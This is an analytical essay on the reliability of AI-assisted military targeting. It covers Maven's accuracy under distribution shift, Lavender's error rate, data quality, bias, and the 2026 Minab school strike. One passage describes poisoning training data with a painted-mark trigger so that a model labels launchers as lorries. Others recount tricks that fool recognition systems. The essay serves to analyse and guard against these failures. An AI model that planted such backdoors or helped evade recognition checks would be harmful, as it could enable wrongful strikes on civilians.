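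Probabilities still matter in law. Officers always act on incomplete evidence, and one who makes an honest and reasonable mistake has not necessarily committed a crime. But the treaties set no probability at which an attack becomes lawful, so a software threshold can't replace the legal judgement.

### When conditions change

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which people use it. The change of base rate described above is one form. Another is a change in how objects or their surroundings look.

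French recounts an experiment in which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin trained a model to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the model answered "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal. Such a model looks accurate as long as the test photographs also show wolves in snow and huskies without it. The researchers had made it bad on purpose to find out whether people would notice. Many of their subjects, graduate students with some machine learning training, trusted it until they learned what it was relying on. A launcher model could have the same defect if the launchers in its training images were all parked on sand.

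Maven's first deployment involved distribution shift, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). The team had trained its algorithms on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East. A few days into the trial, the algorithms identified people, cars and types of building correctly about 60 per cent of the time. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said the new location had more scrub, fewer buildings, and animals that had not appeared in certain videos. The team refined the algorithm six times in about eight days, and its accuracy rose to around 80 per cent.

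The quick improvement suggests that developers can repair some of the damage when they work closely with the analysts who correct the mistakes. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reports a similar case in the 18th Airborne Corps, where soldiers noticed that Maven performed worse as the weather changed and worked with developers to improve it. Developers can also build separate models for different conditions. Whitworth said in GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis* that his agency had many models because it could tailor them to different situations.

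These remedies depend on somebody noticing the change, which is easier when analysts can check the video than when a weapon has already been launched. They also take time, and mistakes made in the first few days can be fatal. An enemy can also cause a shift deliberately. French expects opponents to learn how to fool a recognition system after its first or second use, and she cites students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who got Google's image software to mistake a turtle for a rifle.

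### What is known about Maven's accuracy

According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time in tests, while analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps managed 84 per cent. Maven's training data emphasised deserts, and its success rate fell in other kinds of terrain.

If these figures measure sensitivity, they don't show how many false alarms the analysts or Maven raised, so nobody can calculate a positive predictive value from them. They also don't account for the volume of images. If the analysts have time to look at only a tenth of the images, they will find 84 per cent of the launchers in that tenth, or about 8 per cent of all the launchers. Software that scans every image will find 60 per cent of them, about seven times as many. That is a strong argument for using Maven to search, but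 it doesn't justify letting Maven's label replace an analyst's.

Reports of Maven's early performance also differ. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, Kraus (2026) says that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. That sounds worse than Shanahan's 60 to 80 per cent. The two figures may come from different places or times, or they may measure different things, since a model can recognise most of the real objects in a video and still raise more false alarms than true ones. The special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it, but they later found some value in it. During one raid, it spotted a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed.

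Newer official claims are more favourable but less specific. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, an undated web page, lists improving Maven's models to "meet or exceed human detection" among the agency's achievements but gives no figures. Whitworth told Defense One (2025) that the time between an object appearing and being detected as a potential target had fallen by 80 per cent. He partly credited work on accuracy and efficiency, but the figure measures speed. CSIS wrote in 2026 that Maven's performance had improved "dramatically" since the exercises of 2023 and 2024. Maven may well be much better than it was in 2024, but outsiders can't tell from these claims how much it has improved.

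If better detection protects civilians, one might expect casualty records to show it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation with the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes in Somalia, with at least 25 civilian deaths, in the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017, and 153 strikes, with at least 79 civilian deaths, in the following two years.

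Much of this increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of about 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher rate, about 0.52 per strike. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians also rose, from roughly one in seven to more than one in five.

This does not show that Maven caused the deaths, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had also designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where strikes had previously required near certainty. A more permissive standard could raise the death toll even if detection improved. Faster targeting can also increase the number of strikes, so total wrongful deaths can rise even as the error rate falls.

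### Lavender and the choice of a threshold

Israel has used two decision-support systems in Gaza that raise these questions about people as well as objects. The Gospel searches surveillance data for buildings, equipment and people thought to belong to the enemy, and recommends targets to an analyst. Lavender focuses on individuals. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing intelligence officers, reported that it rated men in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that it had listed tens of thousands of them. They also reported that officers approved names after seconds of review, despite knowing that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

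The number of men wrongly listed depends heavily on what the 10 per cent is a percentage of. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* calls it a "false positive rate", which normally means the share of non-militants whom Lavender flagged. Suppose Lavender scored 500,000 men, including 30,000 militants, and flagged every militant. A false positive rate of 10 per cent would add 47,000 other men to the list, and more than 60 per cent of the names would be wrong. If 10 per cent is instead the share of *listed* men who were not militants, which is the more natural reading of the original report, a list of 30,000 names would include 3,000 non-militants. Republic World gives no source for its version.

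The Israeli military rejected the account and denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

Later reporting has cast doubt on part of the first account. In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) call the claim of seconds-long reviews "likely incorrect". Citing 2024 reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin, they write that the use of Lavender instead reflected the levels of confidence human commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. A footnote resting on one journalist's work can't settle the matter, and it does not address the 10 per cent figure. But Kahn and colleagues also say that Israel used Lavender to generate targeting recommendations, which is hard to reconcile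 with the military's description of it as a mere database.

If the claim about the confidence levels is right, the commanders bear more responsibility, because a person chose how much doubt was acceptable. Lowering the required score on a ranked list of men from 90 to 70, for example, might increase the number of names selected from 10,000 to 30,000 without any change to the software. Most of the added names would be those of the men about whom the evidence was weakest. An investigator would therefore need to know who set the threshold, what error rate they expected at that level, and whether they changed it when they wanted more targets. Without the scores and the results of checks on them, outsiders can't be confident which of the two accounts of how officers used the list is correct.

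### What no error rate measures

A detection can be correct even when the attack that follows is wrong. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, according to Shabibi. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He says they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. A test of vehicle detection would count Maven's result as a true positive whether or not Barakat's account is true.

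French tells of an American tank commander in Somalia in 1992, Colonel Michael Campbell, whose superiors ordered him to destroy three enemy tanks at the edge of a poor community. As his unit approached, the turrets turned towards it, and his crews urged him to fire. He hesitated, and children climbed out of the hatches. The enemy had abandoned the tanks overnight, and the children had been playing in them. Recognition software that made no errors would have labelled all three objects correctly as tanks.

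An error rate is also measured against a set of categories, which may be the wrong ones. Manson told Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) that Microsoft, one of Maven's early contractors, once found it too hard to teach a model finer classes and reduced them to "people" and "vehicles". Experienced human screeners could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket, but the difference might be only three pixels. Two broad classes are easier for a model to get right, but they give an officer less help in deciding who may be a target. Manson stressed that this early case does not represent today's algorithms.

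More detailed classes don't remove the difficulty when the category is a legal one. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, whom French quotes, notes that Additional Protocol I essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, which gives a programmer no features for a system to detect. Developers may turn to substitutes such as hostile intent, but French cites an American airport-security programme that tried and failed to spot dangerous passengers by their behaviour. The psychologist Phil Rubin told Congress that reading hostility from "micro-expressions" was snake oil. A model could agree with the programme's trained observers 99 per cent of the time and still be unable to identify dangerous passengers, because the observers couldn't identify them either. Lavender's 10 per cent error rate raises a similar question, since it depends on whom the checkers counted as a militant.

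Finally, an overall error rate can hide errors that fall mostly on one group. French argues that it would be unethical to deploy a medical triage system that made fewer mistakes than human medics but consistently underestimated the chances of survival of one race or gender. The same problem can arise in targeting. Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 civilians belong to a majority and 1,000 to a minority, and that human analysts wrongly flag 5 per cent of each group, or 500 people in total. A machine that wrongly flags 1 per cent of the majority and 30 per cent of the minority makes only 390 mistakes, but members of the minority are six times as likely to be wrongly flagged as they were by the analysts. A model that relied on phone contacts could have a similarly high error rate for militants' relatives, who have innocent reasons to call the same numbers as militants. Testers can find the problem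 by calculating a separate error rate for each group, if they know which groups to compare and who belongs to them.

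## How data quality limits what can be trusted

Testers can calculate a system's error rate only by comparing its answers with answers that a person has recorded as correct. If that person labels a crane as a launcher, the test will count the system as correct when it makes the same mistake. The records a system uses in operation can also be wrong. If a seven-year-old list of military sites includes a depot that has since become a clinic, software that uses the list will rank the clinic as a military site, even if its ranking method is flawless.

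### What makes data good or bad

*Trusting AI* (Pfaff, Lowrance et al., 2023) advises commanders to monitor four qualities of the data that feeds a model: correctness (which it calls accuracy), completeness, consistency and timeliness. The study was written for the US Army War College and is based on targeting exercises of the 18th Airborne Corps. It ties correctness closely to provenance, which deserves to be listed separately. A system that learns from examples also needs representative samples and sound labels.

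| Quality | What it requires | How it can fail in war |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The record matches the thing it describes | A typing error puts a launcher one street away, on a block of flats |
| Completeness | Nothing that the decision needs is missing | A staff has satellite images of a town but not the drone video an ally took there |
| Timeliness | The data is recent enough for the decision | The launcher in this morning's photograph had driven off by noon |
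| Consistency | Everyone records the same thing in the same way | Two units use different coordinate systems, and one launcher becomes two targets |
| Provenance | Users can trace where the data came from and who changed it | A staff buys vehicle images from a company that can't show who had access to them |
| Representativeness | The examples cover the people and conditions the system will meet | A model learns to recognise tanks from desert photographs and then has to find them in snow |
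| Soundness of labels | Each label describes what is really there | An analyst labels every man of fighting age at a site "combatant" |

Pfaff and colleagues want headquarters to have a dashboard that shows each data source, any known security breach and the date of the last update. Staff could use it to spot blank fields or late updates, but not to tell whether a man in a picture had been wrongly labeled a combatant. The qualities that are easiest to monitor may therefore not be the ones that matter most.

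In *Benchmark II*, their report on a conference held by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Afina and Mannsperger (2026) warn against treating data as a neutral record of reality, because people decide what to capture, what to discard and how to categorise the rest. A Dutch defence ministry official said at the conference that, in the ministry's experience, data governance takes roughly 80 per cent of the effort needed to make an AI system work. Afina and Mannsperger don't explain how this was measured, so it is probably best read as a practitioner's estimate.

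### Two kinds of data, and who can repair them

*Training data* is the set of examples a model learns from. *Operational data* is the set of records, images and signals that people and sensors feed to a system while it is in use.

A fault in training data becomes part of the model and is present wherever the model is used. An intelligence officer who notices the fault can report it or stop using the model, but only developers with better examples can retrain the model. A fault in operational data affects the cases that depend on it, and the people who keep the records can often correct it the same day without changing the model. Developers can't make these corrections themselves because they don't know, for example, that a warehouse near the front became a shelter last month.

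In war, it is hard to avoid differences between the data an AI system was trained on and the data it encounters in use. In *Known Unknowns*, a report for UNIDIR, Holland Michel (2021) argues that fighting constantly prevents autonomous systems from collecting data that is complete, relevant, accurate and aligned with the data their developers used. He concludes that they will certainly fail in ways no one can anticipate. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives the example of an infrared sensor that mistakes a cluster of warm radiators for people. Soldiers can watch for this error if testers have already seen it, but otherwise they have no reason to doubt the machine until the shooting is over.

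Many faults in data can be foreseen to some extent. A staff can estimate how many of its records are out of date, for example, without knowing which ones. Holland Michel called the failures of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable" when UNIDIR (2021) released the report, but "unforeseeable" is too strong for faults like these.

### Scarce examples and contested labels

Armed forces often have few pictures of the things they most want to find. Enemies hide their launchers, and some new equipment appears only once a war has started. Secrecy also limits the size and variety of military collections. Deng (2023), in *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, adds that part of the problem is organisational. Unlabelled images are of little use for teaching a model to tell a launcher from a lorry, and in a 2020 survey of American defence personnel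 that Deng cites, only 32 per cent of civilians and 13 per cent of active-duty troops said their agency had the systems to label data effectively.

Pfaff and colleagues show how developers could at least disclose gaps in their data by providing a sample *model card*, a standard summary of what a model does and the data it was trained on. Their imaginary model sorts tracked vehicles into six classes and was trained on 15,000 labelled commercial images collected between 2000 and 2019. According to a warning on the card, the images include none of one adversary's new tanks. A commander who has read it will not conclude from a lack of detections that those tanks are absent.

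More images would not solve every problem with labels. Two analysts with a clear photograph will usually agree on whether it shows a tank, but whether it shows a combatant depends on the law, what the person was doing and what the analyst assumes about men in that place. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2024), points to research on the practice of assuming that men of a certain age in a specific location are lawful targets. A model trained on labels based on this assumption will learn it, and its output may then look like independent evidence that a man is a combatant when it only repeats the assumption.

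When developers can't observe what they want to detect, they often use a *proxy*, something observable that they expect to go with it. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) describes a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, although migrant workers may use them heavily too. Another system might classify groups of armed men as targets in a place where people carry rifles to hunt or to celebrate. A third might mistake a religious gathering for a temporary command centre. The risk of such errors is greatest when fighters wear no uniform, because developers then have to build the target profile from assumptions about behaviour. Better cameras don't help much here, because a system can correctly recognise a rifle and still mistake the hunter carrying it for a fighter.

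### How bad labels hide themselves

Wrong labels in test data can lead a buyer who compares scores to choose the worse of two models. In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 images, each labelled "launcher" or "other", 50 of the labels are wrong. A model that has learned to make the same 50 mistakes would match every label and score 100 per cent, although it is right only 95 per cent of the time. A model that identified all 1,000 objects correctly would score 95 per cent.

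Wrong labels can also make a model look worse than it is. If the model and the labellers each make mistakes on 5 per cent of the images, but independently of each other, the model agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong:

(0.95 × 0.95) + (0.05 × 0.05) = 0.905

The model scores 90.5 per cent, although its true accuracy is 95 per cent. The score is too high only if enough of the model's mistakes match mistakes in the test labels. They are likely to match when the same people, following the same rule, have labelled both the training images and the test images, even if the test images are new to the model. Developers often create this situation by setting aside part of one labelled collection for testing, as on the sample model card.

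Checks in the field can fail in the same way. Pfaff and colleagues suggest checking a model's calibration by how often analysts overturn its identifications, which should be about 20 per cent of the time when it reports 80 per cent confidence. This is a good way to catch a model that has become overconfident, but it can't catch a mistake that the analysts share. Finding one requires evidence the labellers didn't have, such as a photograph taken on the ground or a second team's results from other sensors. Even that may not settle who is a combatant, since two teams can agree on every fact about a man and still disagree about his status.

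### People missing from the sample

Blanchard and Bruun trace bias in military AI to society, to data processing and algorithm development, and to how people use the system. The data can fail to represent some people at any of these points. Cameras may rarely have filmed them, labellers may not have recognised them, or troops may have taken the model to a country its developers hadn't planned for.

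Bruun and Bo distinguish between civilians whom a system mistakes for threats and civilians whom it doesn't detect at all. Their example of the second is people in wheelchairs, whom a model may miss if they hardly appear in its training data. If a care home has 50 residents, 30 of them in wheelchairs, a model that detects 95 per cent of the people on foot but only 40 per cent of the wheelchair users would count 19 people on foot and 12 in wheelchairs. An officer considering an attack nearby would then weigh its military value against the danger to 31 people instead of 50. The attack could be unlawful even if the officer's judgement about what harm is excessive were sound.

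Collecting more varied data is the obvious remedy, but as Bruun and Bo point out, making a data set reflect a local population more closely requires more surveillance of that population. An army that wanted its model to recognise the residents of care homes would need images of them, and it could use the same images for other purposes. Bruun and Bo also consider it nearly impossible to remove every bias. For autonomous weapons, whose users may be unable to check an output after launch, they recommend limiting use to situations that do not depend on assessing people, such as attacks on clearly identifiable military objects in areas without civilians.

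### Synthetic data

Developers who lack real examples can generate artificial ones, called *synthetic data*. This data usually imitates the statistical properties of an original collection, but developers can also build it from knowledge of how something works. In Deng's example, someone who understands the physics can produce data on how dice of different weights would roll, without throwing any.

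For a launcher model, a graphics program could generate thousands of images of a digital launcher in snow, at dusk or half hidden by trees. Because the program sets each launcher's position, it can label every image automatically and correctly. It can also include more of the rare views that the real collection lacks.

Synthetic images work well for physical objects whose appearance the developers know. They help much less with a new tank that nobody has photographed, because the artist has to guess what it looks like. They offer almost no help with identifying a "combatant", because the developers would have to decide in advance which simulated people were combatants, and the program would then reproduce that decision in the labels of thousands of images. Synthetic data that imitates a biased collection can also repeat the bias on a larger scale. UNIDIR, in an announcement of a seminar on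 the subject, calls synthetic data "no panacea" and says it can worsen the problems it is meant to solve. Deng, who is more optimistic, wrote in 2023 that its use in international security was still mostly experimental. Developers who train a system on artificial images therefore still need real ones to test it.

### Poisoned training data

An enemy may corrupt training data on purpose, which engineers call *poisoning*. Someone with access to the training images might relabel launchers as lorries wherever they carry a certain painted mark. The model would learn to associate the mark with lorries, and the enemy could later paint it on real launchers. Ordinary tests would miss the problem if the test images didn't include the mark. Pfaff and colleagues warn that an attacker could teach a model to ignore an entire class of object. They describe this as a possibility, not as something an enemy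 has done in a war.

Commercial data increases the risk. Armed forces may be unable to verify the data they buy, and the seller may have little incentive to protect it or to tell every customer about a breach. Military data is also vulnerable, because analysts tend to assume that classified information is accurate, and a cyberattack on a central store could corrupt much of it at once.

### Records that go out of date

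Even a record that was correct when someone wrote it becomes less reliable with age. Imagine a list of 1,000 military sites, all correct when analysts compiled it seven years ago. If 2 per cent of the sites change use each year, and none changes back, the share of wrong records after *t* years is:

1 − 0.98^*t*

After seven years this comes to about 13 per cent, or roughly 132 sites. The 2 per cent is made up for the example, and real rates will differ between, say, airfields and rented offices.

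No algorithm can pick out the 132 by reading only the list, because the entry for a depot that closed looks just like the entry for one that is still open. The best it can do is use the date to attach a 13 per cent chance of error to every entry. That warning is useful, but an officer can't tell from it which building to leave alone. Somebody has to look at the sites again. By the same formula, the staff would have to recheck every site roughly every two and a half years to keep the share of wrong records below 5 per cent.

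A peacetime schedule for updating a target list is too slow in war. Armies abandon bases and families move into empty buildings, so the information goes out of date faster just as staff begin to use the list. Crootof (2026) writes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that insufficient or inappropriate data probably led to the strike on the school in Minab.

### Databases that do not meet

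Often somebody already knows that a site has changed. A health ministry may list a clinic under its new name while the targeting database still lists a depot at the same address. If the two records have no common identifier and give slightly different positions, a software search for the depot may never find the clinic's record.

Deng's survey figures suggest how common such gaps were in the US military in 2020. Only 29 per cent of respondents said that more than three-quarters of the data reached the appropriate people. Among active-duty personnel, just 11 per cent thought that this much reached the appropriate analysts, and 65 per cent said that warfighters spent more time looking for the right data than using it. These figures reflect respondents' impressions, and Maven has since brought many sources together on one screen. But someone still has to decide whether two entries describe the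 same building and, if they conflict, which one is right. The newer entry is not necessarily more accurate, because it may be a hasty copy of an old one.

### Deception in the field

An enemy who can't tamper with the training data can still manipulate what the sensors record. Crootof describes a test by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA in which eight US Marines tried to get past a system trained to detect them. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box and one pretended to be a fir tree. All eight succeeded. Checking the data for errors would not have helped, because the camera recorded the scene accurately but the system had not learned that a box might hide a person.

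Researchers have fooled civilian systems with even simpler methods. Popular Science reports that a team used a strip of tape to make the 3 on a 35 mph sign look more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85. In another experiment, an object-recognition program identified an apple as an iPod because the apple had a paper label with "iPod" written on it.

Commanders can make such tricks harder by combining different kinds of sensor, because a box that hides a Marine from an ordinary camera may not hide his body heat. But an enemy who learns which sensors matter can try to deceive those as well. A deception can also succeed without causing a wrong strike since, as Afina and Mannsperger point out, an attacker may only want to make decision-makers doubt their system and hesitate.

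### Guesses that become facts

An AI system's output is an estimate, but a database can easily present it as fact. Suppose a vision model labels a vehicle "launcher" with 60 per cent confidence, and the software that files the report keeps the label but drops the score. A second program reads the report and marks the site as a launch area. A language model then includes the launch area in a summary. An analyst who searches the archive finds three records that agree, although all three depend on the same uncertain identification of one vehicle.

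Mistaking copies of a report for independent reports can cause a large error. If a launcher is as likely to be present as absent, and a report of one is four times as likely when it is there as when it isn't, a single report raises the probability that it is there from 50 to 80 per cent. Three independent reports would raise it to about 98 per cent, but three copies of the same report leave it at 80. An analyst who can't tell that they are copies may think the probability is 98 per cent.

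Such errors can also cross borders. Afina and Mannsperger describe how an enemy could plant a false detection in a system that feeds a warning process, producing an intelligence assessment that spreads through allied networks before anyone notices. Correcting the first database would not correct the copies that had already spread. Holland Michel told Popular Science of a similar danger with a reconnaissance drone that wrongly rates an area as very unlikely to contain civilians. Soldiers acting on its assessment wouldn't necessarily know that it was faulty, and in a fast-moving fight they might have no time to check.

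### Keeping track of where data came from

The best protection against copied guesses is a record of the data's origin that stays with the data. Pfaff and colleagues' model card assigns every detected object a unique number and records its location, the time, the model's classification and confidence, and whether an analyst approved it. The number stays with the object through to the targeting system. An analyst who found the same number in three documents would know that all three relied on one detection.

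Training data needs a record of who collected each batch, who labelled it, by what rule, and who has changed it since. If developers discover that an intruder altered one batch, they can remove it and retrain the model. Without that record, they may have to distrust the entire collection. The Pentagon's 2020 data strategy requires data to carry information about its protection, lineage and pedigree, but the requirement alone doesn't add missing information to old records.

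Labelling only some machine-written content can mislead people about the rest. Afina and Mannsperger cite research reported by Google in which roughly one in seven users took unlabelled content to be unmodified. If a headquarters marks only some of its machine-written reports, analysts may likewise assume that a person wrote the unmarked ones. The Netherlands makes each military command responsible for its own data within a central framework, reasoning that the people who use a system are best placed to look after its data. However, those people also have the least time to do this during a war.

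### Whether AI can find the bad data

Armed forces killed civilians because of bad data long before they used AI for targeting. Crootof cites research on more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan. Software could plausibly help, because it can compare new satellite images with old records, find duplicate entries for one building, and flag a "launcher" whose coordinates are in the sea, across thousands of sites that no analyst has time to revisit.

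Of the 1,000 seven-year-old records discussed earlier, 132 were wrong. A program could compare each record with a recent image to find sites that had changed. If it caught 80 per cent of the changes and raised false alarms on 10 per cent of the unchanged sites, it would flag about 193 records, and analysts could recheck those instead of all 1,000. About 26 of the 807 unflagged records would still be wrong, an error rate of 3 per cent instead of 13. If a real program performed that well, it would be negligent not to use it.

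But the program needs recent images, which the old list could not supply, as well as dates on the records and a way to match each record to the right building. Its developers have to measure its miss rate on a sample that people have checked by other means; otherwise the 3 per cent is untested. When the program flags a site, someone must be able to keep it off the target list until an analyst has looked at it. Records that are simply too old can be stopped without AI, using a date field and a rule that no site may stay on the list after a certain time without a fresh check.

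The 26 remaining errors would also tend to involve buildings that changed use without changing in appearance. A program that compares images will catch a depot that has been demolished or turned into a football pitch, but it is most likely to miss a former ammunition warehouse where families now sleep.

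## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The site had been a school for most of a decade, but the US military's main target database still listed it as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful of Iran's armed forces.

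By mid-October 2026 the US government had not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon had not released its investigation. The fullest account of that investigation is Bloomberg's September report, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It draws on officials directly involved in the inquiry, who asked for anonymity and said they could not share everything. They described smaller failures that accumulated, rather than one catastrophic decision. Anyone can check the satellite images and the school's website, but the account of what happened inside the military depends largely on these officials' word.

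### The death toll

Early death counts were higher than later ones. In March, NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 deaths. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reported at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials, and a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the number at 175 or more.

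In early April the prosecutor in Minab announced a final toll of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists the dead as 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Of the students, 73 were boys, although many reports call the school a girls' school. Drop Site News interviewed teachers, parents and rescue workers and also arrived at a toll of at least 156, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded, and Bloomberg reports at least 123 children killed. The later figures agree closely, though some of them may derive from the prosecutor's list.

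### A school on the edge of a base

The public evidence is strongest on the building's change from part of an IRGC naval compound to a separate school. NPR's satellite images show that a wall went up between the school and the compound sometime from 2013 to 2016, and Bloomberg found that the walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school had a website and years of online activity, and the Slovenian report *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo* adds that it appeared on Google Maps.

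The rest of the compound was still military. Missiles hit at least six other buildings there, and Reuters notes that the school was the northernmost building hit. The planners were therefore attacking a real base but wrongly treated at least one building, the school, as part of it.

The strikes also hit a public health clinic. NPR reports that the clinic was walled off from the base around 2024 and opened in 2025. An analyst who rechecked the compound in 2020 would have found the school but not the clinic.

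### The 2019 note and the target database

Bloomberg reported in June that an American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and logged them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets. Analysts reviewed the building several more times, but nobody updated the database.

All of this comes from unnamed officials, and the note's wording is not public. The headline of The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a note "saying one was a school", but the article mentions only a note about changes. A note about a new wall should have prompted a second look, whereas one that identified a school should have taken the building off the list.

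The target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees it, plans to replace it with a more automated system called MARS, but the transition is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, pointed to long-standing deficiencies. Target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, so the outdated entry for Minab had precedents. When Bloomberg asked the agency about the flaws and the delay, a spokesperson did not address them directly but said its analysts' work was thorough.

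MARS might not have saved the school even if it had arrived on time. It would have needed a connection to the tool that held the note, and someone would still have had to decide that the note justified reclassifying the building.

### Old images and bypassed warnings

NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the image from 2018, which already shows the painted walls and the pitch, because seven years before the strike was early 2019. The military's image may have been older than reported, or too coarse. Reviewers may also have seen the school in the image and not recognised it, in which case a newer image might not have helped.

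CNN reported in July that senior military officials had received repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), CNN's three sources said the officials bypassed the warnings. Common Dreams reports that the reason given was "expediency".

This seems to conflict with a report in The New Indian Express, drawing on Bloomberg, that confidence in the site's military classification remained high at every stage of review. Both accounts could be true, because a warning that a whole list is out of date does not cast doubt on any particular building. The only adequate response would have been to recheck the list, or at least the sites on it that the military was about to attack.

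### Maven and the first day's pace

The school went into Maven under its old classification, along with other potential targets, and Maven recommended it as one of the targets for the first day. The error probably also made the building look more urgent than many others, because it was labelled as an IRGC naval site and US Central Command (Centcom) had made the IRGC's navy a high priority.

In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel relied on the software too much and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* points out that there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided on its own to attack the school.

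Reports differ on the role that Claude, the language model used with Maven, played in the wider campaign. According to The Decoder, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. Neither account connects Claude to the entry for the school.

The White House had demanded an overwhelming opening assault, which officials said left less time to finalise targets. The New Indian Express reports that talks with Iran collapsed shortly before the assault, leaving staff only days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets. How long anyone spent assessing the Minab site is unknown.

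Time pressure excuses some mistakes more than others. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets differs from acting quickly under attack, especially in an operation of choice. The school was a fixed building that had been on file for years, and the United States chose the day the war began.

### The reviews and the approval

After an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021 because of a misidentification, the Pentagon built up teams to reduce civilian harm. The teams helped draw up lists of sites that forces must not strike, including schools. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut their staff by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, according to people with direct knowledge of the cuts. Centcom's team went from ten people to one, a figure that an unnamed official had also given NPR in March.

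No one on these teams reviewed the Minab site. Officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the group out of planning and operations, so a larger team might not have seen the site either. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory. It is uncertain whether a reviewer would have raised doubts about this building.

Other people, including intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, normally review a target as well. These reviews are a weaker safeguard if everyone takes the target's classification from the same database, because their agreement then adds little evidence that the classification is correct.

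Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that reviewers would also normally look over a pre-planned target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they noticed an anomaly, they could ask for software to compare old and new images in detail. It is unclear whether anyone did. American doctrine also includes an optional process, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Centcom did review its targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether it used this process. Either the check most directly aimed at this kind of mistake failed, or somebody decided to skip it. The Pentagon has not said who approved the attack or what information that person saw.

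Jack Shanahan, who once ran Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting profession had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, so much that in 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs.

### Explanations of the strike

Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to ordinary human failings in wartime. Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a closer look at the satellite images or a simple internet search could have prevented it. Human error is a convincing explanation for the original mistake, which the software cannot have caused because the record went wrong at about the time the Pentagon was founding Project Maven. It is a weaker explanation for why nobody caught the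 mistake in 2026. Albergotti compares the human checks that failed with an AI check that, as far as anyone knows, nobody ran. He also wrote six months before officials told Bloomberg about the reliance on Maven.

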